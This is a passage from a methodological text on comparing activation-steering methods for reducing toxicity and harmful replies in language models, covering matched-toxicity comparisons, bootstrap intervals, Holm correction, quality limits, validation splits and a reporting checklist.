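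On Granite, the two ways of comparing lead to opposite conclusions about fluency. The perplexities below are approximate and follow from the published differences.

| Granite-3.1-2B | Average toxicity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.213 | 4.4 |
| Standard vector, strength 3 | 0.050 | 6.0 |
| Selective map, strength 3 | 0.020 | 7.0 |
| Standard vector, strength of about 4.4 | 0.020 | 8.0 |

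When both methods remove the same amount of toxicity, the selective map has lower perplexity than the standard vector, which suggests its text is more fluent. At a strength of 3, the selective map had 17% higher perplexity but left 61% less toxicity. The standard vector needs a strength of about 4.4 to remove as much, and its perplexity then exceeds the selective map's, which is 12.5% lower. On Gemma, the selective map left 39% less toxicity at a strength of 3. The standard vector needs a strength of about 3.7 to match it, and the selective map's perplexity is then 7.2% lower.

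A less successful variant of the map, with 4 clusters instead of 32, shows why the second comparison is necessary. On Granite at a strength of 3, it left 18% less toxicity than the standard vector. At matched toxicity, however, its perplexity was 1.9% higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and its text was clearly more repetitive. Increasing the standard vector's strength would therefore have worked at least as well.

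At matched toxicity, one measure of fluency can also improve while another worsens. Makarov built another pair of methods from only the last token of each comment. On Granite at a strength of 3, the clustered version's perplexity was 3.7 points lower than the vector's at the same toxicity, a far larger gain than in the main comparison. But its share of distinct four-word sequences was also lower, by 0.040. Part of the apparent gain in fluency may therefore come from repetition, which lowers perplexity. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, because the selective map's output was less repetitive than the standard vector's at matched toxicity.

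It is unclear why the selective map works better, but some of its advantage may come from a better overall direction. Makarov also tested a nearly constant push, made from the same clusters, that treats almost all tokens alike. At strengths of 2 and 3, this push left 14 to 30% less toxicity than the standard vector at the same strength.

### Pairing, intervals and multiple tests

Running both methods on the same prompts makes the comparison of toxicity scores more precise, as it does for defence rates. The researcher subtracts one method's score from the other's for each prompt and averages the differences. For the selective map on Granite at a strength of 3, the average difference was −0.0305, with a 95% interval of ±0.0059.

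In a prompt-by-prompt comparison on Granite at a strength of 2, the selective map lowered toxicity by more than 0.05 relative to the standard vector on 10.2% of the prompts, raised it by more than 0.05 on 7.0%, and made little difference on the rest. The selective map does lower toxicity on average, but increases on some prompts offset much of the reduction on others.

There is no simple formula for the uncertainty of a median compared with an interpolated point on a curve, so Makarov used a bootstrap to estimate it. Makarov drew 3,000 prompts at random from the original 3,000, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, then recalculated both curves and the gain, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which runs from 0.58 to 1.44 points of perplexity for the selective map's gain on Granite at a strength of 3.

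These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A clustered method also depends on a random starting point, so Makarov fitted the selective map twice more. At strengths of 2 and 3, its perplexity at matched toxicity remained lower than the standard vector's, but the difference varied considerably, from 3.9 to 10.5% on Gemma and from 7.1 to 18.4% on Granite.

Testing many methods and strengths creates another problem. Makarov's main set of toxicity comparisons has 54 tests: nine methods at three strengths on two models. If no method differed from its baseline and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be:

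1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.94

Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. The smallest of the 54 must be below 0.05 ÷ 54, or about 0.0009, the next below 0.05 ÷ 53, and so on. The first result to miss its threshold and all those after it count as not significant. The selective map's lower toxicity at strengths of 2 and 3 remained significant on both models, while the small differences at a strength of 1 did not.

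The bootstrap intervals for perplexity at matched toxicity have no such correction. Makarov checked them with the stricter Bonferroni method, which applies the smallest threshold, here 0.05 ÷ 54, to every test. All the selective map's gains at strengths of 2 and 3 remained significant except Gemma's at a strength of 2. He used 100,000 resamples for this check because, with 2,000, fewer than one on average would fall beyond each end of so wide an interval.

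A result that is not significant doesn't show that two methods are equal, because the test may be too small to detect a difference. To support a claim of equality, a researcher sets a margin in advance and checks whether the whole interval lies inside it. Makarov used this approach to compare CHaRS, the published method from which he developed the selective map, with adding the standard vector at every layer. He set margins of ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity, and all eight intervals fell within them. This is good evidence that CHaRS and the simpler method perform alike in that setting.

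### Other classifiers and harmless prompts

A comparison at matched toxicity depends on the classifier used to measure toxicity. Makarov repeated the matching with three other classifiers: one trained on offensive tweets, one trained on ToxiGen, and JEV, a commercial model that classifies text as toxic or not. The table shows the selective map's median perplexity relative to the standard vector's at the same toxicity.

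| Toxicity matched under | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −3.4% | −7.2% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| Offensive tweets | −2.1% | −5.5% | −0.9% | −3.2% |
| ToxiGen | −2.4% | −4.1% | −7.6% | −7.1% |
| JEV | −1.4% | −4.8% | −3.9% | −6.4% |

The selective map is ahead in every cell, but 4 of the 16 gains in the table are not significant, and the three alternative classifiers give smaller gains than toxic-bert in all but one cell. The choice of classifier doesn't affect the perplexity of the outputs, but it changes the strength at which the standard vector counts as equally effective. For example, on Granite at a strength of 3, the selective map reduced toxicity by only 18% according to the tweet classifier, compared with 61% according to toxic-bert. When the reduction to match is smaller, the standard vector needs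 less extra strength and loses less fluency.

The gains may be largest under toxic-bert because the steering methods and this classifier were both trained on Jigsaw comments. Makarov suggests the advantage may come largely from profanity and slurs. The study had no human raters.

Makarov ran the methods on another 3,000 prompts with toxicity scores below 0.5 to test how steering affects fluency when there is no toxicity to prevent. At a strength of 3, every method raised median perplexity on these prompts by 23 to 37% over the unsteered model. The selective map raised it slightly more than the standard vector on Gemma (25% against 23%) and clearly more on Granite (37% against 28%).

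Here too, it helps to compare the methods at settings that remove the same amount of toxicity from the toxic prompts. Makarov found the strength at which the standard vector matched the selective map at a strength of 2. At those settings, the selective map raised perplexity on the harmless prompts by 0.15 points less than the vector on Gemma and 0.44 points less on Granite. The loss of fluency at a strength of 3 is still large enough that an operator might prefer a weaker setting of either method.

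### Limits on text quality

The alternative to matching toxicity is to set a limit on damage and find which method removes the most toxicity within it. This suits an operator who already knows how much damage is acceptable.

Bodin and colleagues set their limit by the share of broken responses, ending each curve in their graphs at the first strength where that share exceeds 10%. They steered two models with 8 billion parameters towards or away from refusal, using 100 prompts from each of five test sets. A language model labelled every response as refusal, compliance, off-topic or gibberish.

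This rule is easy to understand and prevents a total collapse from counting as success. But with 100 prompts, it allows 10 broken responses and not 11, and the standard error of a 10% rate is 3 percentage points, so chance can decide where a curve ends. In a toxicity test, the rule would also let broken text raise the defence rate by as much as 10 percentage points.

The paper's main score counts a prompt as a success if any tested strength produces a fluent response of the desired kind. One prompt may succeed at a strength of 3 and another only at 9, where the response to the first is no longer fluent. Both count as successes, although no single strength works for both. The score therefore measures whether a vector can change the response to each prompt at some strength. An operator who has to choose one strength for all prompts should expect a lower success rate.

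Garg and colleagues use several limits at once. TRACE, their method, assigns each token's hidden state to one of 800 learned patterns. If the pattern is associated with harmful replies, TRACE rotates the hidden state towards a nearby harmless pattern. The default strength is 0.5, and the researchers raised it to 0.75 or 1 only if attack success fell and the outputs met four conditions:

- The average repetition score, as defined for the table of rotation and addition, stayed above 0.5.
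- The average log-perplexity of the replies under the unsteered model rose by no more than 1.
- TRACE changed no more than 90% of the tokens on average.
- No more than 20 of 200 originally safe replies newly failed the text checks.

The first three conditions apply to replies to 200 harmful requests, so the researchers checked quality where TRACE intervened most. But some of the limits are generous. A rise of 1 in log-perplexity multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, and at a repetition score just above 0.5, almost half of the three-word sequences can be repeats.

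The default steering strength was not required to meet every limit. Three of the six settings used in the final test each missed one, including a setting on Llama-3.1-8B with a repetition score of 0.39. The researchers acknowledge that degraded text may explain part of the fall in attack success.

In the same Llama setting, raising the strength from 0.5 to 1 improved the repetition score from 0.39 to 0.57 but worsened the rise in log-perplexity from 0.24 to 1.57, possibly because the model produced less predictable nonsense instead of loops. Under a limit on repetition alone, the strength of 0.5 would have failed and the strength of 1 would have passed.

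### How a limit can change the ranking

The best method can depend on the limit chosen. In this made-up example, the unsteered model has a perplexity of 10 and 20% of its outputs are toxic.

| Perplexity limit | Toxic outputs with method A | Toxic outputs with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 12% | 15% |
| 11 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 9% | 5% |

Method A performs better if perplexity is allowed to rise by up to 5%, but method B performs better if the limit is 20%. Both limits are defensible. If a researcher reported results for only one, readers would not see that the ranking depends on the limit.

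Small changes to a limit can also have large effects. For Qwen3-8B on one of the two TRACE datasets, the repetition score was 0.54 at a strength of 0.5, 0.51 at 0.75 and 0.47 at 1. The limit, an arbitrary minimum score of 0.5, selected the middle strength, with 30% attack success. A minimum of 0.45 would have allowed the highest strength, with 21%, and a minimum of 0.52 would have kept the default strength of 0.5, with 41%.

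Garg and colleagues also compared two versions of TRACE on the same model and dataset. The standard version makes smaller changes for patterns less strongly associated with harm, and the uniform version treats all harmful patterns alike. At a strength of 0.5, the uniform version had 17% attack success, compared with 41% for the standard version, but it failed the quality limits. The full sweep allows a fairer comparison, because the standard version at a strength of 1 had 21% attack success, close to the uniform version's result at 0.5. It had nearly the same repetition score (0.47 against 0.43) but broke 17 of the 200 safe replies, compared with 30 for the uniform version. At similar attack success, the clearest benefit of the weighting is therefore less damage to safe replies.

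Two methods that meet the same limit may damage the model by different amounts. Under the 5% limit that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set in their DSAS tests, perplexity on Gemma 2 2B could rise from 14.81 to about 15.55. Plain CAA raised it to 15.52, while CAST raised it only to 14.83. CAST may have stayed so far below the perplexity limit because a stronger setting would have broken the separate limit on benchmark accuracy or would not have reduced toxicity further. When the tested strengths are widely spaced, a method can also finish well below a limit because the next strength would exceed it.

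The researchers argue that their limits don't affect the ranking of DSAS, because its curve is better than those of the plain methods over the whole range. Showing this is the best way to justify any single limit, and it requires the full curves.

### Choosing strengths on separate prompts

If a researcher tests many strengths and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. Suppose 20 strengths all have a true defence rate of 80%, and the researcher tests each on a separate set of 200 outputs. The standard error of each measured rate is 2.8 percentage points, and the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average. Using the same prompts for all the strengths reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. A method with more parameters to tune also creates more chances for a lucky result than a plain steering vector, which has only one.

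Researchers should divide the prompts into a validation set and a test set in advance. They use the validation set to choose the strength, layer and other settings, then run the chosen settings once on the test set. Every method, including the baseline, should get a similar amount of tuning. Neither set should include the prompts used to build the steering vector.

Garg and colleagues followed this approach, using 200 harmful and 200 safe validation examples for each model and dataset. In four of the six cases, attack success was higher on the test set than in validation, by up to 7 points. Ordinary sampling error could explain much of this gap, but validation results can still differ from the final ones by that much.

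Makarov had no separate set of prompts for choosing his configurations. He chose them partly from pilot runs on the same 3,000 prompts he used for the final comparison, which he lists as a limitation. Results on a second model, at other layers and under other classifiers make it less likely that the selective map did best by chance, but its measured advantage may be somewhat inflated.

### A reporting checklist

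A paper that compares steering methods should give readers:

- **The unsteered baseline**, with the same prompts, decoding settings and classifier version as the steered models.
- **The full sweep**, including the strengths that broke the text, with the layer and the length of the steering vector. If the paper recommends one strength, it should explain the rule and name the prompts used to choose it.
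- **Two fluency measures** that fail on different kinds of damage, such as perplexity under an outside model and the share of repeated word sequences.
- **The share of broken outputs** at each strength, and how many of them the classifier labelled non-toxic.
- **The joint success rate** at each strength, with the thresholds for toxicity and fluency.
- **Intervals** for the main differences, paired by prompt, with the total number of comparisons and any correction for them.
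- **A second classifier** trained on different data, with toxicity matched again under its scores.
- **Harmless prompts**, tested at the same strengths as the toxic ones.
- **Sample outputs** drawn at random from the steered and unsteered models, at the recommended strength and at the next one up.
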